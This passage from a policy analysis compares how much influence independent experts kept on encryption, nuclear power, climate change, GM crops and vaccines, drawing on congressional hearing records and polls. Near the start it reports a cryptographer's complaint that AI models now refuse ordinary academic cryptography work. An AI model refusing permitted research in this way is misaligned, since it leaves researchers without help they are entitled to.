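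OpenAI and Anthropic answered on 5 December with a joint statement that did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though none in the American post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep customers from using their models to develop attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work should proceed.

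The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but history supports her argument. Mathematicians at GCHQ had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but Diffie, Hellman and others still found them independently.

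The companies' statement cites her argument approvingly, although its restrictions will hinder some of the research she wants to protect. Anthropic has since banned customers from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It expects this to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions with its Opus models, but that is not very reassuring because cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that models have begun refusing his colleagues' ordinary academic work. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears the NSA could finally stifle independent research in the field. The agency denies that it wants to slow technological progress and says it is protecting the companies from foreign spies.

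Several of the academics' old advantages are missing here. In the 1990s the software industry wanted fewer restrictions, but the leading AI companies have so far cooperated with this one. PGP kept working after the government objected to it, while a company can change what its model will do for every customer overnight. Because the companies have not published the weaknesses, outside experts cannot check how serious they are or whether the secrecy is justified.

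The secrecy has a purpose, because publishing a working attack on a cipher that banks still use could do real damage before they replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks governments can restrict this kind of mathematics in practice and that the government should decide the rules. But he estimates Chinese models will catch up in about a year, and warns that a pause leaves defenders not knowing what an attacker might break first.

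## What kept experts influential: the cases compared

Independent experts never controlled the agenda on encryption, as they once did on the other four issues, yet they have lost less influence there than climate scientists or vaccine specialists have. A comparison therefore has to separate the influence experts started with from the influence they kept. It also has to go period by period, because the politics of nuclear power in 1975 had little in common with those of 1955.

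The table below places each period by salience and party conflict. The placements are judgements based on the histories, and a few could go elsewhere. Vaccines, for example, received a lot of hostile coverage around 2000, but most parents still heard about them from a doctor.

| | Parties not divided | Parties divided |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Nuclear power, late 1940s to late 1960s; vaccines, 1964 to 2019, apart from occasional scares; GM crops in the United States, most years since 1986; encryption, most years | Control of the nuclear regulator, since 2025 |
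| High salience | Nuclear power, 1945–46 and the 1970s; climate change, 1988–92; GM crops in Europe, from 1996; encryption, during the Clipper and iPhone disputes | Nuclear power, around 1980; climate change in the United States, since the late 1990s; vaccines, since 2021 |

American nuclear engineers and European biologists lost control of prominent issues that did not divide the parties. Climate scientists gained some control around 1988, when their issue drew mostly sympathetic attention. So experts can lose control without party conflict, and they do not always lose it when an issue becomes prominent.

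Party conflict still affected how much influence experts lost. Climate change and vaccines were the only cases in which an administration dismissed a field's official advisers and replaced them with critics of the mainstream view.

The nuclear regulator is the one case of party conflict with little public attention. The president dismissed a commissioner and set new deadlines, which suggests that a determined administration doesn't need a public controversy to intervene. But many nuclear engineers wanted faster licensing, so it is hard to say that the field as a whole lost.

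| Issue | Agenda-setting power | Influence on decisions | Public trust | What went first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Lost between 1971 and 1977 | Kept on reactor safety, under more White House pressure since 2025 | Probably fell as press coverage turned hostile around 1970 | Probably trust |
| Climate change, United States | Lost between 1993 and 1997 | Partly kept until 2025–26 | Fell among Republicans from the late 1990s | Agenda |
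| GM crops, Europe | Lost between 1996 and 1999 | Kept on imports, mostly lost on cultivation | BSE had damaged it before the crops arrived | Trust |
| GM crops, United States | Kept on approvals, lost on labels in 2016 | Kept | Many people doubted the food's safety | Trust, but little else followed |
| Vaccines, United States | Lost in 2025 | Kept with most doctors and more than twenty states | Fell, mostly among Republicans, from 2020 | Trust |
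| Encryption, United States | Never held | Kept | No clear change | Nothing lost |

Experts usually lost the public's trust before they lost control of the agenda, but the first loss did not always lead to the second. Most Americans did not accept that GM food was safe, yet the agencies went on approving GM crops for decades.

### Unity and conduct

Agreement among experts probably helps them stay influential by leaving opponents with no credible expert to call. Cryptographers agreed with one another and kept their influence. Nuclear specialists mostly agreed too, but a few dissenters gave the critics expert witnesses of their own. Opponents can still find credible experts when a field is nearly unanimous, as the campaign against climate science showed. Climate scientists have the most formal procedure for agreement of the five fields, and they still lost the regulation that rested on their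 findings.

The experts' own conduct explains part of the nuclear case, since the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its advisers' doubts about the reactor near Detroit. It explains little of the European dispute over GM crops, in which biologists lost public trust because of what ministers had said about the safety of beef. The experts who behave badly are also not always the ones who lose their positions. Critics of the Covid-19 response mostly objected to school closures and to officials such as Fauci, but Kennedy dismissed the members of ACIP, who had not closed any schools.

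### Legal protection and its weak point

ACIP is also the best example of legal protection working. Congress wrote ACIP into several laws, and the committee kept control of the vaccine schedule through two decades of hostile publicity. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the counterexample. Its members were politicians, but its control over atomic energy bills also protected the nuclear specialists who shared their aims. Although this was the strongest legal monopoly in the five histories, Congress abolished the committee within months of the House turning against it.

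A law can require a panel to exist and agencies to consult it, but somebody has to choose the members, and the law protects the experts only until that person turns against them. Kennedy needed no new law to dismiss 17 advisers. The court could undo only part of what he did, blocking most of his appointees but not reinstating the people they had replaced. By October 2026, as Raymond reported, the panel had cancelled two meetings and would probably cancel a third. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that the panel could not meet because any new members might also be blocked. A health secretary who dislikes a panel's advice can therefore at least stop the panel from giving it. The president can also go around the panel. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes an executive order in which Trump recommended fewer vaccines for most children and told parents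 and doctors to space out the rest.

Staggered terms are the usual remedy because they keep any one president from quickly appointing a majority. They don't help if the president can dismiss members at will. After the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, the Federal Reserve is one of the few bodies whose members still have both staggered terms and protection from dismissal at will.

Experts who did not depend on a politician for their posts resisted political control better. The National Academies paid for their own climate review, and the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule. But neither can require an agency or an insurer to follow its advice. Experts usually get that power only from a government, which then has a say in choosing them.

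### Allies, industries and attention

Allies in both parties helped cryptographers defeat one proposal after another. The nuclear establishment of the 1970s also had strong supporters in both parties, but it lost in the courts and then in a fight among House Democrats. Climate scientists had Republican allies such as John McCain when the cap-and-trade bills failed. Cryptographers may have done better than climate scientists because their allies mostly had to stop a law rather than pass one.

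The explanation based on an organised industry tied to one party fits climate change best, and a comparison of 25 countries gives it some support. Matthew Hornsey, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and two colleagues surveyed 5,323 people and found no relationship between conservatism and climate scepticism in countries with low carbon emissions. According to Alliance for Science's *Study links US conspiracy theorists and climate change deniers* (2018), the relationship was stronger in high-emitting countries such as the United States and Australia, and Hornsey suggested that conservatives there had more of a stake in fossil fuels. However, high emissions also go with wealth, long car journeys and large houses, so people may be defending their own way of life rather than an industry.

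Vaccines do not fit the industry explanation. Drug companies make money from vaccines and give to politicians in both parties, and the Republican administration that took over ACIP acted against the companies' interests.

Low public attention protected American regulators of GM crops, who worked under rules that few people had heard of, but it did not protect the nuclear regulator in 2025. Vaccine experts kept control during the autism scare despite heavy public attention, because their critics had no way to change the vaccine schedule. Low attention seems to help mainly by keeping opponents from looking for a venue where they can change policy, and it helps little once they have one.

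### Acting without government

Cryptographers could put their advice into practice while the argument continued, because programmers and companies such as WhatsApp needed no permission to offer encryption.

Private action worked against the experts on GM crops in Europe. Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé removed modified ingredients without a law requiring it, and the biologists who thought the food safe could not make them reverse the decision. Experts benefit from private action only if the firms want what the experts recommend. Climate scientists are in an even weaker position, because they can publish an assessment without the government but cannot limit anyone's emissions. Vaccine specialists are somewhere in between, because most doctors still follow their advice but insurers have to be willing to pay for the vaccines.

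### The ozone treaty

Ozone depletion resembles climate change but had a very different outcome. In both cases scientists warned that invisible gases would spread around the world, stay in the atmosphere for decades and do slow harm. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs by half. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* records that the US Senate approved the treaty 83–0 on 14 March 1988, and United Press International's *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reports that the debate took two minutes. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against the kind of climate treaty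 that negotiators were about to sign in Kyoto.

Stronger evidence can't explain the difference. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee how little the negotiators had known. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalled that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. British scientists had reported a seasonal "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Hard evidence against CFCs came after the protocol was signed.

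Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, uses this history to dispute the popular view that governments acted because scientists agreed. An earlier article, *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006), points out that governments agreed ambitious rules on ozone while the science was uncertain, and much weaker ones on climate despite a broad consensus. It credits the ozone rules to pressure from leading countries and a public expectation that something would happen.

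Cost probably mattered more than either. Five companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. American consumers had already cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the federal government banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. According to Grundmann, American producers then complained that European rivals had an unfair advantage, so a treaty binding everyone had some appeal. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American companies accepted international controls.

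In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), the law professor Cass Sunstein compares the estimated costs and benefits of the two treaties. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. The estimated benefit was $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. Sunstein grants that these figures are open to question and that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but no systematic analysis at the time reached the opposite conclusion. By contrast, prominent forecasts for the Kyoto Protocol gave the United States the largest costs and placed the worst damage elsewhere. The two cases therefore involve roughly the same kind of science but differ in the cost of acting on it.

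The price may also explain why doubt about ozone never caught on. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding note in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* that chemical companies and some officials tried to spread it, but there was little sign of a grassroots movement of ozone sceptics. Yet Benedick recalled that when the British government stopped funding the mission that had found the Antarctic hole, American chemical manufacturers made up the money because they wanted the question settled either way.

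Benedick himself gave more credit to the experts' conduct. He had insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, and he blamed some environmental groups for exaggerating global warming after the hot summer of 1988. His opponents inside the Reagan administration unintentionally helped him by suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, which drew so much ridicule that Reagan reaffirmed the strong American position. Restraint was probably good advice, but it is easier when the remedy is cheap, and Benedick was explaining his own success.

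The government didn't need public anxiety to act on ozone depletion, either. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

The treaty's later history is a cleaner test of party conflict. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69–27, according to Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*. Every vote against it came from a Republican, even though American manufacturers supported it. The treaty no longer had unanimous support because it was now partly about climate change, but with industry in favour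 the amendment still passed easily.

### Climate politics in other rich countries

In 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies (Bell, Poushter and colleagues, 2021, *In Response to Climate Change, Citizens in Advanced Economies Are Willing To*). Among Americans, 94 percent on the left but only 45 percent on the right said they would make at least some changes to how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. In addition, 87 percent of American liberals and 28 percent of conservatives were concerned that climate change would harm them personally. This 59-point gap was the largest in the survey, followed by 41 points in Australia, 35 in the Netherlands, and 30 in both Canada and Sweden.

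Pew asked about ideology in 14 of the 17 places, and in all 14, people on the left were more concerned than people on the right. In ten of them, though, most people on the right were concerned too. It seems normal for the left to be more concerned, but the American gap is unusually large.

The comparison has weaknesses. Americans answered online while everyone else spoke to an interviewer by telephone, and the American questionnaire used "liberal" and "conservative" where others used "left" and "right". Ideology is also not the same as party, and neither question measured whether people believed scientists. Hornsey and colleagues asked more directly about scepticism and also found its link with ideology stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24 countries.

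Public concern is a poor guide to what governments do. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, but 44 percent of Swedes expected climate change to harm them, the lowest share of the 17, compared with 60 percent of Americans.

Britain shows that agreement between parties can last a long time without being permanent. In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The Act created an expert committee to advise on emissions limits, and governments of both main parties accepted the limits it recommended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

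### Nuclear power in France and Germany

French and German engineers worked with similar reactors. In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large reactor programme without a parliamentary vote. The state-owned electricity company built the reactors, and engineers from a few elite schools ran the company, the atomic energy agency and much of the industry ministry. The Communists, their allied trade unions and the Gaullist right all supported nuclear power, so opponents had no large party to turn to. In 1977 a police grenade killed a protester at the site of an experimental reactor in Creys-Malville, but construction continued. By the late 1980s reactors produced about 70 percent of French electricity.

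West German opponents had more ways to challenge nuclear power. State governments issued the licences, and administrative courts could suspend them. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, a court withdrew the building permit two years later, and the plant never opened. Proportional representation also let the Greens, a small party, win seats in parliament in 1983. In 1998 they joined the federal government, which then agreed to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

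The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued in 1986 that differences like these in political institutions strongly affected what anti-nuclear movements achieved. The comparison supports him, and his argument also fits the history of GM crops, where European opponents could block approvals and American ones could not. But Germany also had plenty of coal and France had very little, so French governments had a stronger reason to ignore the protests.

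Loss of trust did not decide nuclear policy in France either. Officials played down the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, and people joked for years that the cloud had stopped at the border, but the programme continued. Party bargaining had more effect on policy. Before the 2012 election, the Socialists agreed with the Greens to reduce the country's dependence on nuclear power, and a 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear's share of electricity to half. Parliament dropped the target in 2023.

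### Why five famous cases prove less than they seem to

The comparison tests seven possible causes on only five issues, mostly in one country, so there is some support for almost any explanation. The causes also tended to occur together. Between 1992 and 1997, American climate politics gained a costly proposal, a Democratic champion in the White House, a Republican Congress and an organised campaign of doubt, and we can't tell from five issues how much each contributed. Even the ozone treaty had both cheap substitutes and a cooperative industry.

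A more serious problem is that all five issues were chosen because people fought over them. Technical subjects that never became disputes are missing, including some closely related to the famous ones. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria, the kind of organism that had alarmed the Cambridge city council six years earlier. Diabetics took it, and hardly anybody campaigned against it. American and European cheesemakers have long used an enzyme made by engineered microbes. Since 1998 American millers have had to add folic acid to enriched flour to prevent birth defects, which amounts to medicating a whole population, and the parties have never divided over it. Specialists also write the rules for certifying aircraft and testing newborns' blood, mostly without interference.

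Even with these omissions, the five cases show that unity doesn't guarantee influence, because at least one united field lost control. But they can't show how often unity works, because the fields in which it worked best may never have made the news. They probably also exaggerate how often experts lose control.

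## What records of Congress show

Researchers can count congressional committee hearings, the witnesses who testified and the scientific papers in the documents, for quiet subjects as well as famous disputes. Baumgartner and Jones did this for nuclear hearings, and later researchers extended the method to every subject Congress takes up.

None of these counts measures influence directly. A chair who has already decided on a bill can invite a scientist to argue for it, and a witness can cite papers that members never read. Members may also care little about witnesses' answers. In *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper, Ban, Park and You studied how members questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded (made political speeches instead of seeking information) more with these witnesses, especially on issues that divided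 the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university.

### Who gets to testify

The same three political scientists, Ban, Park and You, compiled the fullest record of witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?* covers 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, at which 755,540 witnesses appeared. The committee's chair has the final say over most invitations, but since 1970 the rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings.

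Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses, and people from universities and think tanks made up 8.45 percent. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17 percent. The researchers' share has risen gradually, but the total number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its peak in the late 1970s, so fewer researchers may be testifying even though their share is larger.

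Ban and colleagues also compared how experts and other witnesses talk by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The measure is crude, since a witness can use analytical words to make a bad argument, but the result gives some reason to think that the choice of witnesses matters.

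Committees invited relatively more researchers when they were still exploring a subject and had no particular bill to consider. Once there was a bill, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. Experts therefore have the best chance of being heard early, before a chair has taken a position.

Party conflict sometimes helped outside experts. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two points, from an average of 9.3 percent. Ban and colleagues think committees distrusted officials who worked for the other party's president and turned to researchers instead. The shift away from officials was clearest on the president's priority issues.

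Congress also needs staff who can find the right experts. From 1972 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies and helped committees judge competing scientific claims. The new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 and also cut committee staff. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most with the others, before and after the closure. The share of witnesses who were researchers fell by at least 24 percent in those two committees relative to the rest, even though they had lost their in-house advisers. The size of the fall is uncertain because the affected group had only two committees, but this is the clearest case in the witness records of a party's decision reducing the supply of expertise.

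Otherwise, the researchers' share of witnesses did not depend on which party ran the House. Democratic majorities invited more union witnesses and fewer from trade associations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for a larger role for scientists, reported in *Partisanship, Industry Influence, and the House Science Committee* (2014) that the share of industry witnesses before the committee rose under both parties between 2001 and 2012, while the share of independent academics fell to its lowest level in 2011–12.

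### How much research each party cites

The parties differ much more in the research that committees cite. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang searched a database of 122 million scientific publications for matches to the research cited in 49,345 reports and hearing records from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

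The share of documents citing at least one scientific paper rose from under 20 percent in 1995 to more than 35 percent in 2020. The share rose under both parties, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

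When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations in the following two-year term. Furnas and colleagues found no such change in the terms before the switch. This is good evidence that party control itself made a difference and that a committee's subject does not explain the gap between the parties.

The research that Republican committees did cite was nearly as prominent as the research Democratic committees cited. Among papers that only one party's committees cited, 48 percent of the Democratic ones and 44 percent of the Republican ones were in the top 5 percent of their field for citations by other scientists.

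Republicans may cite less research because they trust scientists less. In a survey that accompanied the study, 44.1 percent of Democratic political professionals completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 9.9 percent of Republican ones. Scientists are also mostly Democrats and may choose subjects that interest Democratic politicians, which would leave Republicans with less to cite. Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans made up the difference by inviting more witnesses who were not researchers.

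### Whether the parties cite the same research

Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in both parties' documents. The overlap is low mostly because many papers were cited only once, and a single citation can't come from both parties. The figure therefore means little without an estimate of how much overlap to expect by chance.

If each party supplied half of all citations and party made no difference to what people cite, a paper with two citations would have both from Democrats a quarter of the time, both from Republicans a quarter of the time, and one from each half the time. A paper with three citations would be cited by both parties three quarters of the time. In general, if one party supplies a share *p* of all citations, a paper with *n* citations has a chance of about 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of being cited by both. An uneven split lowers the chance, so if one party supplied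 70 percent of citations, a paper with two would be cited by both only 42 percent of the time.

Furnas and colleagues estimated how often both parties would cite the same paper by chance. They shuffled the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party the same. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, they expected 58.7 percent to be cited by both parties, but only 31.1 percent were. For think tanks, the expected share was 50.6 percent and the actual share was 20.5 percent. In Congress, the gap closed only for papers with 14 or more citations, which are about one in a thousand.

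Some of the shortfall in Congress may come from timing. The researchers assigned each document to the party that controlled the committee, so two hearings in the same year that cite the same new paper will often count for the same party. But the shortfall was larger for left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks, which publish at the same time. The method also makes the parties look more alike than they are, because it counts a paper cited by a Republican's chosen witness before a Democratic committee as a Democratic citation.

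The parties also cited different research when they worked on the same issue. Furnas and colleagues paired documents with nearly identical titles and found about as little overlap in their citations as before. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute mostly cited research on who gains from an increase, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research on whether an increase reduces employment. Of the 62 papers the two documents cited, one appeared in both. Each institute chose the question that suited it without having to reject any finding, and economists had no way to make either consider both questions.

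### The papers both sides use

Few papers are cited by both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, pooled the congressional and think-tank documents and found that 6.7 percent of papers were cited by both sides, compared with an expected 14.08 percent. They used the same collection of documents as the 2025 study but counted differently, so the lower figure does not mean that overlap had fallen.

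Other scientists had cited the papers that both sides used about 63 times as often as the average paper of the same field and year, and the papers that only one side used about 35 times as often. The shared papers were also older and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). They clustered in economics and markets, taxation, health-care costs and drug pricing. They were rare on race, gender and inequality, and absent on climate. Furnas told Northwestern University, in *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, that "the more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be".

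Left- and right-leaning think tanks seem to have drawn on different climate research. In a working paper that preceded the 2025 article, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) compared think-tank documents on the weather. Left-leaning documents tended to cite research on the economic costs of climate change and on adapting to it, while right-leaning ones were much more likely to cite research on past ice ages and on how extra carbon dioxide affects plants.

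How often the two parties cite the same papers does not reliably predict which experts' advice Congress follows. Computer science had one of the lowest rates of shared citations, at 20 to 25 percent of what chance would produce, yet cryptographers have had allies in both parties for thirty years. Cryptography is a small part of the field, but its case shows that members of Congress can follow experts' advice without citing them.

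Furnas and Wang describe their results as correlational. Think-tank documents that cited a shared paper later received 36.9 percent more citations from other policy documents, and the difference was larger for right-leaning think tanks. Citing widely respected research may make a report more credible, or better analysts may write reports that others would cite anyway. The data also cannot show whether the two sides share little climate research because of politics or because little of it is useful to both. Furnas told Kellogg Insight for *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026) that one side may cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably, so a shared citation doesn't always mean agreement.

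### Two counts of the same climate debate

Two studies of climate hearings appear to contradict each other. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) examined 287 testimonies at 37 hearings between 1990 and 1997. It compared five prominent sceptics with all the natural scientists who testified, except those who ran government programmes or represented industry or environmental groups. After the Republican victory in 1994, the two groups testified about equally often.

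Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues coded 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007 in *Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change* (2015). Scientists gave 752 of them, and 446 of those included a view on whether the climate was warming. Scientists affirmed that it was in 384 of these (86.1 percent), were unsure in 53 and denied it in 9. Even when Republicans controlled both chambers, 77.4 percent affirmed it, compared with 89.3 percent under Democratic control.

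Much of the difference between the two studies comes from whom they counted as scientists. Liu and colleagues included researchers in government, companies and advocacy groups as well as universities. If a hearing had one well-known sceptic, one university climatologist and three scientists who run federal research programmes, and all but the sceptic affirmed warming, McCright and Dunlap would count one scientist on each side. Liu and colleagues would probably count four out of five affirming it.

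The earlier study also covers far fewer testimonies. The five sceptics testified once in 1995, four times in 1996 and once in 1997, so the rough equality depends on a few appearances. It also came mostly from a fall in the number of mainstream scientists. They gave 34 of 71 testimonies in 1992 and one of 26 in 1997, when people from industry and conservative think tanks gave 14. The mainstream scientists' share began to fall after 1992, while Democrats still controlled Congress. By 1997 the debate was about what a treaty would cost, which may have led committees to prefer witnesses from affected industries to climatologists, as Ban and colleagues would predict.

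A sceptic might also agree that the planet had warmed but doubt that people caused it or that it mattered. Liu and colleagues coded views on the cause separately, and 78.3 percent of the scientists who addressed it attributed the warming at least partly to human activity.

The larger study is the better guide to what Congress heard over four decades. Liu and colleagues found that divided testimony from scientists did not explain why members disputed the science. But a member looking for a reason to doubt needed only one credentialed witness, and McCright and Dunlap show that Republican committees supplied one. Of the 614 testimonies in which scientists took a position on policy, 587 favoured action of some kind. Congress heard this advice for decades without limiting greenhouse gases, so a lack of access to committees clearly wasn't the problem.

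### A gap that has not widened

Furnas and colleagues found that the overlap in the research cited by the two parties stayed fairly stable from the mid-1990s to 2021, even as the parties became much more hostile to each other. Both parties also cited more science than before. Neither trend suggests that experts steadily lost influence, although more citations need not mean more influence. Committees may cite outside research partly because Congress now has less expertise of its own.

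The decline could have happened earlier. Nuclear specialists lost their monopoly in the 1970s and climate scientists lost much of their agenda-setting power by 1997, so data that start in 1995 would miss most of both changes. It is also possible that the parties never shared much research and that nobody had counted. The data end before 2025, when the administration dismissed the vaccine panel and the people writing the climate assessment. They also cover committees and think tanks, not the agencies where those dismissals happened.

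## What surveys show

American voters differ by party much more on climate change than on nuclear power, and in 2016 they hardly differed on GM food or encryption. The gap on vaccines depends heavily on which vaccine a pollster asks about. The table gives one question on each issue and the share of each party who agreed. The clearest comparisons on GM food and encryption are ten years old.

| Issue | Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Earlier gap |
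|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Human pollution is the main cause of warming (2026) | 90% | 28% | 62 points | 20 points in 2001 |
| Vaccines | The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweigh its risks (2025) | 92% | 78% | 14 points | Smaller in 2016, when 91% of Republicans agreed |
| Nuclear power | The government should encourage it (2026) | 38% | 54% | 16 points | 10 points in 2022 |
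| GM crops | GM food is worse for people's health (2016) | 40% | 39% | 1 point | None known |
| Encryption | Apple should unlock the San Bernardino iPhone (2016) | 55% | 56% | 1 point | None known |

### How the gaps have moved

Democrats and Republicans once had almost identical opinions on climate change. In 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Perceptions of Science in America*. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought so in March 2026. Six percent of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them.

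Gallup's question in the table contrasts human pollution with natural changes as the cause of warming. The Pew Research Center survey in Kennedy and Pula (2026), *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, also let people say that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure. With those options, 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans chose human activity. The gap between the parties in Pew's surveys has grown from 46 to 54 points since 2016, almost entirely because more Democrats now choose human activity. About four in ten Republicans under 30 do so, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over.

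The share of Republicans who thought healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine to attend public school fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in October 2025, while Democrats' views stayed about the same (Pew Research Center, *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?*, 2025). The partisan gap is much wider for some vaccines than for others. In a January poll, KFF (2026) found that 79 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were confident that Covid-19 vaccines were safe, a gap of 51 points, compared with 24 points for the hepatitis B vaccine. In October, KFF (2026) still found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines in both parties.

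Gallup's newest vaccine poll found a slight recovery in the perceived importance of childhood vaccination (Brenan, 2026, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*). In October 2026, 72 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, up from 69 percent two years earlier but well below 84 percent in 2019 and 94 percent in 2001 (Walker, 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*).

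Walker also writes that only 27 percent of Republicans gave either of those answers, down from 52 percent in 2019. This can't be right, because Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 46 percent of adults. The national figure could then be no higher than about 66 percent, even if everyone else had given one of those answers. The 27 percent is probably the share who chose "extremely important".

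Support for nuclear power has risen in both parties. Between 2020 and 2025, the share who wanted more plants grew by 16 points among Republicans, to 69 percent, and by 15 points among Democrats, to 52 percent (Pew Research Center, *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, 2025). The gap between the parties was 17 points in that survey, but other questions produce different gaps. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reported a gap of 28 points in March 2025, partly because Gallup counted independents separately. A year later, Gallup asked whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, and the gap was 10 points, the narrowest of six energy sources (Gallup, *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026).

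The nuclear figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). The apparent widening of the gap between the parties from 10 to 16 points may not mean much, because a 6-point change only just exceeds the margin of error. Each party's figure in that poll has a margin of about 2.7 points, which makes the margin almost 4 points for the gap between the parties and about 5 for a change between two such gaps.

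On encryption, the wording of the question mattered far more than party. In February 2016, Pew asked whether Apple should unlock the San Bernardino iPhone to help the FBI, and 51 percent said yes while 38 percent said no. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month told people that Apple feared it would have to help in later cases and would expose its customers to hackers. In that poll, 46 percent agreed with Apple and 35 percent disagreed.

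### What Kahan found in 2015

In 2015 Dan Kahan wrote a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, about a large national survey in which people rated various risks. Democrats and Republicans were far apart on climate change, guns and fracking, but hardly differed on childhood vaccines or GM food. He complained that journalists greatly overstated how many scientific subjects divided the parties.

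Other evidence from the time supports him. In 2015 Pew published the comparison of scientists' and the public's views that Hicks later discussed. The gap on whether GM food was safe was 51 points, larger than the gap on climate change. But according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Pew found that party and ideology strongly affected people's views on climate change, but not on vaccines or GM food. Scientists and the public can therefore disagree widely on an issue even when the parties do not.

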